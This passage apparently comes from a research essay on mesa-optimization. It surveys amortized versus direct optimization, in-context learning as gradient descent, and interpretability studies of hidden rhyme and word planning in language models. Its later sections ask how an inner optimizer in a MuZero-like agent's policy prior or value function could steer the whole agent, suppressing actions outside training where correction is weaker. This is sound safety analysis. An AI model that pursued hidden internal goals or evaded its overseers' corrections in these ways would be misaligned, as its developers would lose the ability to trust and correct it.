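The ideal encoder would output $x/2$. Suppose the trained one does the same, except that it never outputs a mean above 1 or below −1. It is exactly right for readings between −2 and 2, which make up 84% of the readings this model generates. At a reading of 4, it outputs 1 instead of 2 and loses 1 nat. Training barely penalizes this defect because such extreme readings are rare and the average loss over all readings is only about 0.03 nats. Gradient steps starting from the same estimate of 1 would move it to 1.5 and then 1.75, because they follow the score for this particular reading.

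The gradient procedure is an optimizer by the 2019 definition because it searches possible values of $m$ for one with a high score. This encoder, like the bottle cap, is a product of optimization but not an optimizer, because it computes one answer without searching alternatives.

### Planning as inference

Choosing actions can take the same mathematical form. In planning as inference, as Nuijten and de Vries (2026) describe it in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, a predictive model assigns probabilities to actions and future states, and a "preference prior" makes desirable futures more probable. The agent then infers which actions would lead to those futures. One common version weights each action by the exponential of its reward:

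$$p(a \mid s, \text{good outcome}) \propto p(a)\, e^{R(s,a)}$$

If two actions are equally likely beforehand and bring rewards of 2 and 0, the better one gets a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.88$. A planner could do this calculation in every state it reaches. A policy network that outputs 0.88 directly amortizes planning, just as the encoder amortizes inference in the thermometer problem. MuZero's policy prior is an example, since it learns to predict the results of a search.

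Nuijten and de Vries are mainly interested in plans that depend on what the agent finds along the way. In one of their examples, a short route has an obstacle in either the left or the right passage. Suppose getting through is worth 10 and a safe detour is worth 7. "Enter, then go left" and "enter, then go right" are each worth 5 on average, so a planner that scores fixed sequences takes the detour. "Enter, then take whichever passage is open" is worth 10. A tree search can represent this conditional plan as branches, but a joint probability distribution over future states and actions can also represent it without a tree, as long as later actions can depend on later states.

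Nuijten and de Vries tested this in a small maze where a safe exit gives a reward of 0.33 and the best outcome gives 1. To earn the full reward, the agent has to visit a cue that reveals the goal, then reach the goal from a random position. A tree-search method and a joint distribution with an incentive to seek information both solved the maze. Methods without that incentive ignored the cue, and methods whose later actions could not depend on later states couldn't use it reliably. Nuijten and de Vries claim only that the two approaches can represent the same plans, not that they run the same algorithm. Still, a researcher who looks for a tree of alternatives inside a network could miss a planner that stores its options in a joint distribution.

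### Direct and amortized optimization

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, by Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture, extended the distinction to AI systems in general. Direct optimization computes a response when it is needed, as Monte Carlo tree search does. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from problems to solutions and then applies it. Nearly all supervised learning is amortized by this standard, and so are model-free agents. AlphaGo, MuZero and EfficientZero combine the two.

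Millidge's main claim is that the two kinds generalize differently. A tree search for chess needs only the rules and a lot of computation, and with enough computation it can find moves unlike any it has played. An amortized player has to see millions of games, and in an unfamiliar position it can only extrapolate from them. More computation brings it closer to the distribution of solutions in its data, which may not contain the one we want. For example, if someone asks a perfect model of present-day text for a textbook from the year 2100, it will produce what people today would guess such a book contains.

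Millidge infers that amortized agents are probably safer because their behaviour should stay near their training data, sudden jumps in capability are less likely, and developers could in theory describe their behaviour on new inputs before deployment. The saturated encoder does stay near its training data, since it treats a reading of 4 as if it were 2, but the resulting error goes undetected.

One forum commenter doubted the claim about predictability because known scaling laws describe how models perform on familiar data and give little information about unfamiliar data. Another objected that an agent with unlimited computation would use it to gather experience. Its data could then include the same unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, and removing them might be as hard as preventing a search from finding them.

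Others questioned the boundary between direct and amortized optimization. A chatbot developer with a network that scores answers can generate many answers and return the best one, which is direct, or train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers at the first attempt, which is amortized. A system that writes a program to solve the problem is harder to classify, because it doesn't search over solutions itself but the program might.

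Millidge suggested that training an amortized system could produce a direct optimizer inside it, because for some problems the best way to output the right answer may be to solve the problem directly. Millidge thought that powerful direct optimizers would be difficult to implement in current networks, which process each input in one pass of fixed length, without recurrence or branching. A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the space of such feed-forward networks is very large.

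A feed-forward network can certainly carry out a fixed number of optimization steps, as the thermometer example shows. Each gradient step there amounts to

$$m \leftarrow 0.5\,m + 0.25\,x$$

A network with three layers that each apply this formula outputs 1.75 for a reading of 4. Together, the three layers multiply the reading by 0.4375, so a single layer with that weight would give the same output for every input. We could not distinguish the network that improves an estimate step by step from the one that applies a constant by testing their behaviour. Both do worse than an encoder that has learned to multiply by 0.5.

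### Learning the update rule

Iterative amortized inference falls between the two methods. The system still improves its answer in steps, but a trained network computes each step. In the thermometer example, the network would receive the current mean $m$ and the slope $4 - 2m$ and output a change to $m$. If training allowed only one step, the network could learn to move $m$ by 0.5 times the slope, which gives the correct mean for any reading.

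This also changes how much a learned limitation matters. Suppose neither the update network nor the encoder can output more than 1. The update network moves the mean from 0 to 1, receives a new slope of 2, and then moves the mean from 1 to 2. The encoder stays at 1 however often it runs, because its input never changes.

The final answer now depends on the learned rule as well as on the ELBO. If the network always adds an extra 0.2, the mean settles at 2.2, where the learned updates cancel out, instead of at 2, where the ELBO is highest. This lowers the ELBO by only 0.04 nats, so training might never remove the offset. The system would then converge to a slightly different target from the one its programmers specified.

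Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, apply this idea to learning new tasks. Their example is predicting how objects move on different planets. The laws of motion are the same everywhere, so a system that has learned them needs only to estimate each planet's gravity. They write the prediction for a new input $x$, given data $D$ about the task, as

$$\hat{y} = f_\gamma\big(x,\ g_\varphi(D)\big)$$

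where $g$ extracts information about the task and $f$ uses it. If $f$ is fixed and $g$ is a learned procedure for updating weights, the result is a learned optimizer in the other sense of the term. If $g$ simply passes on the data and $f$ is a transformer, the result is in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Their own method processes the data in small batches and refines its answer after each one, because models that take in everything at once struggle with large datasets.

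Mittal and colleagues note that the split between $f$ and $g$ is partly a convention, since $f$ can take over any computation that $g$ performs. When it does, it is hard to tell which activations represent what the model has inferred about the task and which are part of the prediction. A transformer that learns from its prompt could therefore contain an update rule that nobody designed.

### Attention layers as gradient steps

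von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) looked for such a rule in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They gave small transformers a list of example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new input $x_q$, and trained them to predict the matching output. Each list followed its own linear rule, so the network had to work out the rule from the examples. A conventional method would fit a matrix $W$ by reducing the squared error:

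$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2$$

Starting from $W = 0$, one gradient step of size $\eta$ leads to the prediction

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

An attention layer computes something very similar. It compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the associated values, weighted by the comparisons. Without the softmax that normally rescales the comparisons, the two formulas can match exactly.

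Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule $y = 2x$, and the new input is 3. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first layer predicts $0.1 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$. It also subtracts its predictions for the examples from their labels, leaving 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same formula to these remainders and adds $0.1 \times (1 \times 3 + 2 \times 6) = 1.5$, for a total of 4.5. A third layer brings the prediction to 5.25, and further layers would approach the correct answer of 6.

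This shows that a transformer can take gradient steps. To test whether training produces one that does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this kind on inputs with ten dimensions. Its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. After they corrected for scale, its weights matched the ones they had constructed by hand, and averaging the two sets left the error unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the errors of the layer and the gradient step got worse in the same way. When they applied the layer repeatedly with slightly smaller steps, its error fell exactly as it did for repeated gradient steps.

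Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent. Their behaviour matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer so that the steps make faster progress. A five-layer network matched this variant almost perfectly in behaviour, but averaging the trained and constructed weights now increased the error, so the evidence about the network's mechanism is weaker. Standard transformers with softmax also resembled gradient descent, though less closely.

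Von Oswald and colleagues call these networks mesa-optimizers. The single layer is one of the best-understood cases, because its weights are known and match an optimization step. The layer changes the predictions as a step on the loss $L$ would, but it never computes $L$ or stores the matrix $W$. The first step can also be described more simply as a sum of the example labels, weighted by how similar their inputs are to the new one. Someone who reads "explicitly represented" strictly could raise the same objection here as with the Sokoban network. The objective also concerns only prediction, and these networks don't choose actions.

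### From regression to language models

The networks in the 2022 experiments were trained specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models are trained to predict the next word of ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that this difference is too large to ignore. Showing that some weights make a transformer imitate gradient descent does not show that ordinary training finds such weights.

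Shen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that language models learn from examples in a prompt by gradient descent. If the hand-built construction were scaled to the size of the language model LLaMA, more than 99.99% of the numbers in two of its weight matrices would be zero, whereas LLaMA's actual weights are much denser. Another model, GPT-J, stayed about equally able to learn from examples during a stretch of training in which its weights changed steadily. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples ignores their order, but language models are sensitive to it. Shen and colleagues confirmed this difference on LLaMA-7B with ten orderings of eight news-classification examples.

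The argument from order is the strongest. It rules out an exact equivalence with full-batch gradient descent, but not an imperfect or order-dependent optimizer. The argument from zeros is weaker, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match their construction, so very different weights can perform the same computation. Shen and colleagues themselves conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

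von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) addressed the training objective in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers only to predict the next element of artificial sequences, such as the successive positions of a simple mechanical system. To predict $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ by regression, a network first has to pair each element with the one before it. The trained networks did this. At step 50, a linear probe on the output of the first layer recovered the previous element almost perfectly. When the network could observe only part of the system's state, so that one earlier element was not enough, the probe could recover elements from further back.

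They conclude that training on next-element prediction alone produced a gradient-based learning algorithm spread over several layers. They also designed a "mesa-layer", a hard-coded optimizer that solves the regression problem completely in one step. They did this partly to test the theory, since a network that already approximates regression should benefit from a layer that does it exactly. The sequences were still artificial, so the result resolves the objection about the training objective but not the one about natural text.

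Theory supports the gradient interpretation in simple settings. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Ahn and colleagues showed that the best weights for one layer carry out a single gradient step, adjusted for the shape of the data. But *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) points out that such analyses depend on linear attention, linear regression and tokens that already combine an input with its label.

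In-context learning on real tasks behaves in ways that fit several algorithms. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that it behaves like gradient descent and like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples without optimizing anything. The paper also reviews evidence for optimization methods faster than gradient descent. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a study in which inputs designed to fool one transformer often failed to fool standard learning algorithms, or even a transformer trained from a different random start. If all of these systems ran the same algorithm, the same inputs should fool them. *When Context Sticks* (2026) lists other explanations, including implicit Bayesian inference and attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task.

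A network may also recognize a task it already knows rather than learn a new one. To separate the two, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. In each sequence, one of $K$ tables set the probability of each next symbol given the current one. A network can predict such a sequence by identifying its table and recalling it, or by counting what has followed the current symbol so far. If A has appeared three times and B came next twice, counting gives B a probability of about two thirds after A, even if the table is new to the network.

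The networks memorized the tables when there were fewer than about 94 and learned to count when there were more. With up to an estimated 7,000 tables, networks that had learned to count would eventually switch to memorizing if training continued. The two methods use different circuits. In the memorizing networks, one vector represents the identity of the table, and patching in the vector from a table B sequence made the network give table B's predictions for a sequence from table A.

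Which circuit appears depends partly on which one forms faster. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the counting circuit, without changing what the network could compute, the threshold of 94 roughly doubled. Neither circuit takes gradient steps. One retrieves a stored answer and the other computes a new one with a direct formula, so a network can adapt to new data without running an iterative optimization.

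### Agents that keep learning after training stops

The same question arises for agents. Matt Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind, said in an interview that his group had trained recurrent networks by reinforcement learning on series of related tasks. The networks kept improving at each new task after the researchers froze their weights. The group concluded that a second learning algorithm had formed in the networks' activations. They expected this to happen in any system that has memory and is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of similar tasks. A widely read 2020 forum post presented this process, called meta-reinforcement learning, as a clear case of mesa-optimization.

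For example, an agent might repeatedly choose between two levers, one that pays out 90% of the time and one that pays out 10% of the time, with their positions randomized in each new game. The first choice is a guess, with an expected payout of 0.50. An agent that stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss averages 0.82 on every later turn. An agent that also keeps a running count of the evidence for each lever reaches 0.88 by the fourth turn. Its weights stay fixed while its performance improves, and the count is its only learning algorithm.

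Critics of the forum post made this argument in general terms. When an agent can't see everything it needs to know, the best policy has to depend on what it has observed so far, much as playing Pong requires looking at the ball. Reinforcement learning usually finds policies close to the best one, so the critics considered the result unsurprising and almost no evidence about whether the weights contain a search. Hubinger agreed that it was not evidence about the networks' internal structure. He also explained that the adaptation has to happen inside the network because the training algorithm can update the weights only after the agent has acted, which is too late if the action itself depends on learning something first.

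Researchers who study these agents usually argue that the network's activations track the quantities a Bayesian would need, which would make the network an amortized solution to an inference problem. This is a stronger claim than that the network follows a simple rule. In one experiment, Botvinick's group varied how quickly the payouts changed. With its weights frozen, the network adjusted faster in unstable periods than in stable ones, as people do. This behavior is more sophisticated than repeating a choice that won, but it is also what the best policy for the task would do.

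Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, responded by distinguishing two kinds of mesa-optimizer. Mesa-search considers possible actions or plans and chooses among them. Mesa-control steers toward an outcome by reacting to what it observes, as a thermostat does. Demski saw no evidence of search in the DeepMind result. Control seems less worrying, because a controller doesn't devise strategies from a model of the world. But a learned reinforcement learning algorithm is a much more capable controller than a thermostat, since it can adapt to new situations and produce behaviour that never appeared in training.

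Demski also doubted that every network that adapts is a learner. If rainy days tend to come in runs, a model that predicts the weather should expect more rain after a wet day, and its forecasts during a wet spell will improve with each day it observes. The model needs only a good description of the weather to do this. If the patterns themselves keep changing, the description has to cover so many possibilities that it begins to resemble a general method of learning. Demski wanted to reserve "mesa-learner" for models at the general end of this range and left open where the DeepMind agents belong.

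How much the evidence can show depends on the definition of "mesa-optimizer." If the term covers any network that adapts to observations, then every generally capable agent will qualify, and we learn nothing new from finding another example. If a mesa-optimizer has to perform search, we can't show that a network is one just by showing that it improves with frozen weights.

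## Do language models plan internally when they serve as parts of an agent?

A language model that adapts to its prompt may only be improving its predictions. It starts to influence actions when programmers build an agent around it, where it can fill the roles of several MuZero components at once. It can propose actions like a policy prior, evaluate situations like a value function, and predict the results of actions like a world model. An ordinary program can then run the search.

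*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), which trained a model to write out search trees, also tested this arrangement. A Monte Carlo tree search used a language model to suggest promising moves, estimate their values and predict the position after each move, so the search didn't need a game engine. With this outer search, the system played chess at grandmaster level.

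Many agents have no outer search. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) studies agents of this kind, in which the model writes a thought, takes an action such as running code, reads the result and repeats.

In both designs, people can read some of the planning in the search tree or the text, but other planning could be hidden in the model's activations. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass, and later passes can access the activations at earlier tokens through attention. A plan formed at one token could therefore guide the following sentence without appearing in it.

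### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of hidden planning comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". This line alone doesn't show planning, because the model might have improvised up to the last word and only then chosen a rhyme.

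To find out, the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for part of the network, made of 30 million features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They then traced "rabbit" back to features active at the newline token, the line break before the second line. At that token, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later promoted the word itself. They also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line.

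The tracing describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activations in the real model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model rewrote the line to end in "habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both words and added features for "green". This affected the ending only when they did it at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, when they injected "green" into a poem that began with the moon's gentle light, the model continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

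This meets the stricter version of the second level on the scale of evidence, because the researchers inserted a different plan and the model carried it out. But the inserted word, "green", doesn't rhyme with "light", and no later step rejected it. The injection may have been strong enough to overwhelm any check for rhyme.

It is unclear how often the model plans like this. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so they describe their case studies as selected successes.

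### From "an" to "accountant"

Claude's weights are private, so later studies used open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). Being able to decode the later word is not enough, because a probe could also predict the future outputs of a model that needs no plan, such as one that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

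Their simplest test was a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". They compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Lack of knowledge doesn't explain these failures, because in a similar task about counting dogs, the smaller models could work out the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

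Hanna and Ameisen found features for the planned word that were active before the model wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had correctly chosen it, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to choose it. Both interventions also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so these models seem to have a weaker form of the same mechanism. The interventions hardly affected "a", which the models write by default.

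A feature for "accountant" might directly raise the probability of "an". To test this, the researchers changed the planning features while freezing all the others, and most of the effect disappeared. The planning features therefore seem to act through other features that select the article.

The plan here covers only two words, and the same models planned much less when writing couplets. Near the end of the second line, the larger models retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced that sound with another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhyming. The replacement also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. With the replacement still active, the models were equally likely to produce it after the original wording and after the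 changed wording.

### Why another study found planning in small models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a different conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model by adding a vector to its activations at the end of the first line. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into one with "pain", they used the difference between the average activations for lines with each ending:

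$$s = 1.5\,\left(\bar{x}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{x}_{\text{sick}}\right)$$

Steering changed the end of one couplet's second line from "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". To test whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. After "sun and", for example, "rain" is a likely choice even without the first line. All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. The rates were similar for steered and normal lines, so the topic of the first line can't explain the result. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is present in models with 1 billion parameters or more.

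Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so the model could use either to find a rhyme, whatever the second line contained. Maar and colleagues removed both, which makes their test more sensitive to slight preparation. The two studies' results are compatible if models prepare for a rhyme only over the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads, which affected word choice mainly near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found some features in larger models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

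### A rhyme that researchers can decode but the model doesn't follow

Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of a plan by itself. If researchers change the network's representation of "fright" to resemble that of "fear", the rhyme will also change in a model that doesn't plan and only attends back to that word when it is about to produce the rhyme. The newline is a better place to test, because rhyme information found there is already present at a later position than the word it came from.

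In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested both places in 14 models from three families. Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the newline, and the signal grew with model size. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme. The table gives results for seven of the models, with every layer patched at once.

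| Model | Switches after patching the rhyme word | Switches after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

The outcome depended on the newline only in the largest Gemma model. In that model's early layers, the outcome depended on the rhyme word, and around layer 30 it came to depend on the newline instead. Five attention heads accounted for most of the newline's effect. Patching only the information they carried from the rhyme word to the newline switched the outcome in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for patching the whole newline at the best single layer.

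In the large Qwen and Llama models, the rhyme was easy to decode at the newline, but patching it there had almost no effect. The original rhyme word was still available in these runs, so a model that normally used both sources could have relied on that word instead. The experiment therefore shows that the newline doesn't control the rhyme on its own, but the model may still use it. The experiment also used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples for each.

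Size alone doesn't explain which models pass the plan to the newline. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline in Gemma2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but none in Llama 70B. Nobody has identified what causes the difference.

The gap between decoding and control also appears in longer texts. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters write 2,000 stories. Another model divided these into events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes on the writers' activations predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how often each type occurred overall. However, their advantage over predictors that saw only the text so far was clear only for the next event. Much of the apparent foresight could therefore come from the story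 itself, since an unresolved quarrel makes a later change in a relationship likely whether or not the model has planned one.

Jung and colleagues then used a probe's direction to steer two of the models toward or away from events that change relationships. In OLMo, moderately strong steering toward such events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away from them lowered it by 24. In Gemma, whose events were the easiest to decode, strong steering in either direction lowered the share and often ruined the text. Even the OLMo result doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to prepare its next event, because the steering was applied throughout the story.

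### How many steps fit into one pass

An agent's decisions often depend on a chain of consequences rather than a single later word. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how long a chain a model can follow without writing anything down. In its puzzle, several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and the model has to name the first step toward a given endpoint. Suppose the paths from point 1 are 1–4–7–9, 1–3–8–2 and 1–5–6–10, and the target is 2. The model can work backward from 2 to 8 and then to 3, which is the answer. The prompt presents the links as a list, so the model can't tell which path is correct from the links near the centre.

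Each trained model saw paths of only one length and learned only from whether its final answer was right. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned paths of three steps, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could only prompt with examples, reached seven with its written reasoning switched off. A very large increase in size therefore added only a few steps.

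The limit seems to come mainly from the difficulty of discovering the method. Models trained on five-step paths could solve some eight-step ones, but models trained directly on six to eight steps never did better than guessing. Models trained to write out the backward steps solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. These results fit the earlier worry about reachability, because a method that covers half of a path earns no more reward than a guess. Xu and colleagues point to earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps by training on easy and hard cases together.

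Working backward also removes the need to compare paths, since only one leads back from the target. The tiny transformer's attention was concentrated on that path, so the model seems to have learned to look ahead along a single path without searching.

On tasks that need many steps, models seem to work out the answer as they write their reasoning rather than beforehand. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models for the answer while they worked out whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed near chance, about 50%, until the model had counted the last digit. It then jumped to 97% in a model trained on such tasks. On general-knowledge questions, probes found hints of the answer much earlier, but these were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply at once.

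Of the studies here, only Cui and Luo's examined models during long agent tasks. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed. By the fourth turn of a coding task, skipping a layer affected more of the later layers than in the first, and the same happened in research tasks and work with tables. They interpret this as the model using more of its depth as planning becomes more complex.

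Their measure is the largest change at any position in the text. Later turns contain more text, so this maximum could rise even if the computation at each position stayed the same. The researchers repeated the analysis on other tasks and had Qwen3 process transcripts written by a different model, but neither check controls for length. They didn't look for future actions in the activations, so the results don't reach the first level on the scale of evidence. They also didn't compare models of different sizes from the same family.

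### Looking for the plans a model rejects

Evidence of search would have to include alternatives that the model doesn't choose. In Claude, the candidates "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, and suppressing one led the model to use the other. As with Leela's two lines of play, this could happen without the model comparing them internally. Lindsey and colleagues didn't find a feature that rates how well each word would suit the line.

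Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for rejected alternatives more systematically. They trained small language models to find a path through a network of points with two correct paths and one decoy. They compressed the model's activations before its answer into a code $A$, did the same for a path with a code $B$, and measured how much one reveals about the other:

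$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The mutual information is zero when the codes are independent. On short paths, the activations carried 7.6 times as much information about the correct path that the model didn't choose as about the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45, and the model solved only 60% of the puzzles.

The models therefore keep some information about a second solution, which is the closest any of these studies comes to finding rival plans. But a network that marked every point connected to the goal would also favour both correct paths over the decoy, without representing either as a plan. The researchers measured correlations and didn't intervene, so they can't show that the second path affects the choice.

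*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) reports a null result from a more tightly controlled test using pairs of small symbolic worlds. The model makes the same choice in both worlds of a pair, but a different one of the two rejected options leads onward in each. This removes a shortcut that had undermined one of Sion's earlier probes, which could identify the chosen option and infer the rejected one by elimination. In these worlds, a probe identified the rejected option that leads onward with 52.1% accuracy, which is not reliably better than chance. The model may still have represented that option in a form the probe couldn't detect.

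On the scale of evidence, the article and rhyme experiments reach the second level, because a representation of a later word changes the words before it. The rhyme information at the newline in Qwen and Llama reaches only the first level. The "rabbit" and "habit" finding meets half of what the third level requires, since the model represents alternatives but nobody has found it comparing them. No study here shows a model scoring competing plans against an internal criterion, which the fourth level requires.

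The models in which researchers have traced these plans are also much less capable than the strongest current ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the open models have at most 70 billion parameters. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, planning for articles and short phrases grew stronger with model size, so larger models may plan further ahead. None of these studies examined a language model's internal computation while it proposed or scored actions for an outer search, where an internal preference among plans would most directly affect what the agent does.

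## Could an optimizer in one component steer the whole agent?

An optimizer inside one network can affect the agent only through that network's output. In MuZero, a search hidden in the policy or value network would have to act through the action probabilities or the value estimates. Its influence would depend on how the rest of the agent uses them and on whether training corrects them.

### Three routes to a decision

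Suppose an agent can take either a safe detour or a short route through a passage that may be blocked. The detour is worth 7, and the short route is worth 10 if the passage is open and 0 if it is blocked. Given the agent's observations, the chance that the passage is open is 0.8, so the short route has an expected value of 8 and the agent should take it. Any one of three components could send the agent on the detour, even if the other two are accurate.

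| Component | Faulty output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy prior | A very low probability for the short route | The search never tries the short route |
| Value function | 8 instead of 10 for getting through | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is less than 7 |
| Inference network | A 0.65 chance that the passage is open | 0.65 × 10 = 6.5, which is less than 7 |

A longer search would eventually try the short route despite its low prior. It would not correct the inference network's mistake, because every simulation starts from the same belief. It could correct the value function's mistake only if it reached a known outcome. AlphaZero's search stops when a game is over and takes the result from the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues removed this step from MuZero, which uses the network's value even for finished games.

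Averaging over many simulations reduces scattered errors in the value function but not consistent ones. Overrating one position in a branch of 100 by 0.5 raises the branch's average by only 0.005, while overrating all 100 by 0.05 raises it by 0.05. An optimizer that scored positions by its own criterion would probably cause consistent errors.

The components can't always act as independent checks on one another. MuZero computes its policy and its value from the same latent state, so a computation in the dynamics network could shift both. The components are even less independent when one language model fills every role around a tree search, because a single preference inside the model could affect all of its outputs.

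Components also affect one another through the training data. MuZero's value function learns from games the agent plays. If the prior steers the agent away from sacrifices, the agent gets little practice at following them up and may play badly after the few it makes. The value function would then learn to give low values to positions after a sacrifice, even if a stronger player would win from them.

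### How a low prior keeps an action out of the search

The influence of MuZero's policy prior is easy to calculate. Suppose action A has a prior of 0.9 and an average value of 0.5. Action B has a prior of 0.01, and its value is 0 because the search has not tried it yet. If the search has spent all $n$ simulations so far on A, the selection rule gives these scores:

$$\text{A: } 0.5 + 0.9\,c\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0 + 0.01\,c\,\sqrt{n}$$

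The factor $c$ stays close to 1.25, reaching about 1.33 after 1,600 simulations.

| Simulations so far | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 1,200 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 1,600 | 0.530 | 0.531 |

The search first tries B after about 1,600 simulations, whether B wins or loses the game, because the calculation doesn't use B's true value. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games, so it would choose a move without ever trying B. For the search to try B within 800 simulations, B's prior would have to be about 0.015. With the 50 simulations that MuZero uses in Atari, it would have to be about 0.075.

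Once the search tries B, B's score depends mainly on the value function. If the value function keeps rating the results at 1, B's score stays above A's, and a search of 3,200 simulations would spend about half of them on B. A low prior only delays an action, but a search with a limited number of simulations can end before trying it.

Training partly counteracts this, because MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root of the search when it generates training games of Go, chess or shogi. If the noise raised B's prior to 0.02, the search would try B after about 470 simulations. If the value function then rated B highly, B would receive most of the remaining 330, or about 41% of the total. The policy network trains to match the visit counts, so B's prior would rise sharply. Without the noise, B would get no visits, and training would push its prior even lower.

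MuZero also explores to some extent by sampling moves at random according to their visit counts. In Atari, an action with one of 50 visits has a 2% chance of being selected early in training, when the temperature $T$ is 1. In the last quarter of training, $T$ is 0.25 and the chance is about one in six million. An action with no visits cannot be selected at any temperature.

In Leela's forgotten puzzles, the policy's preference for safe moves was too weak to exclude winning sacrifices from the search. An optimizer that suppressed moves more strongly would risk being corrected in any kind of position that training covers. It could suppress them more freely in unfamiliar positions or after training ends.

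### Could the value function end up following the planner?

MuZero's policy network only assigns probabilities to a fixed set of actions. A more capable agent might have a component that invents plans and predicts their results. In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, and Simon Skade, who posts as Towards_Keeperhood, debated whether such a component could take control of the agent. Their exchange is in *steve2152's Shortform* (Byrnes, 2019), a thread Byrnes started in 2019.

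Byrnes imagines an agent roughly like MuZero, but with general intelligence. A "thought generator" proposes thoughts, including plans and their expected results. A value function trained on rewards scores each thought, and the agent pursues those that score well.

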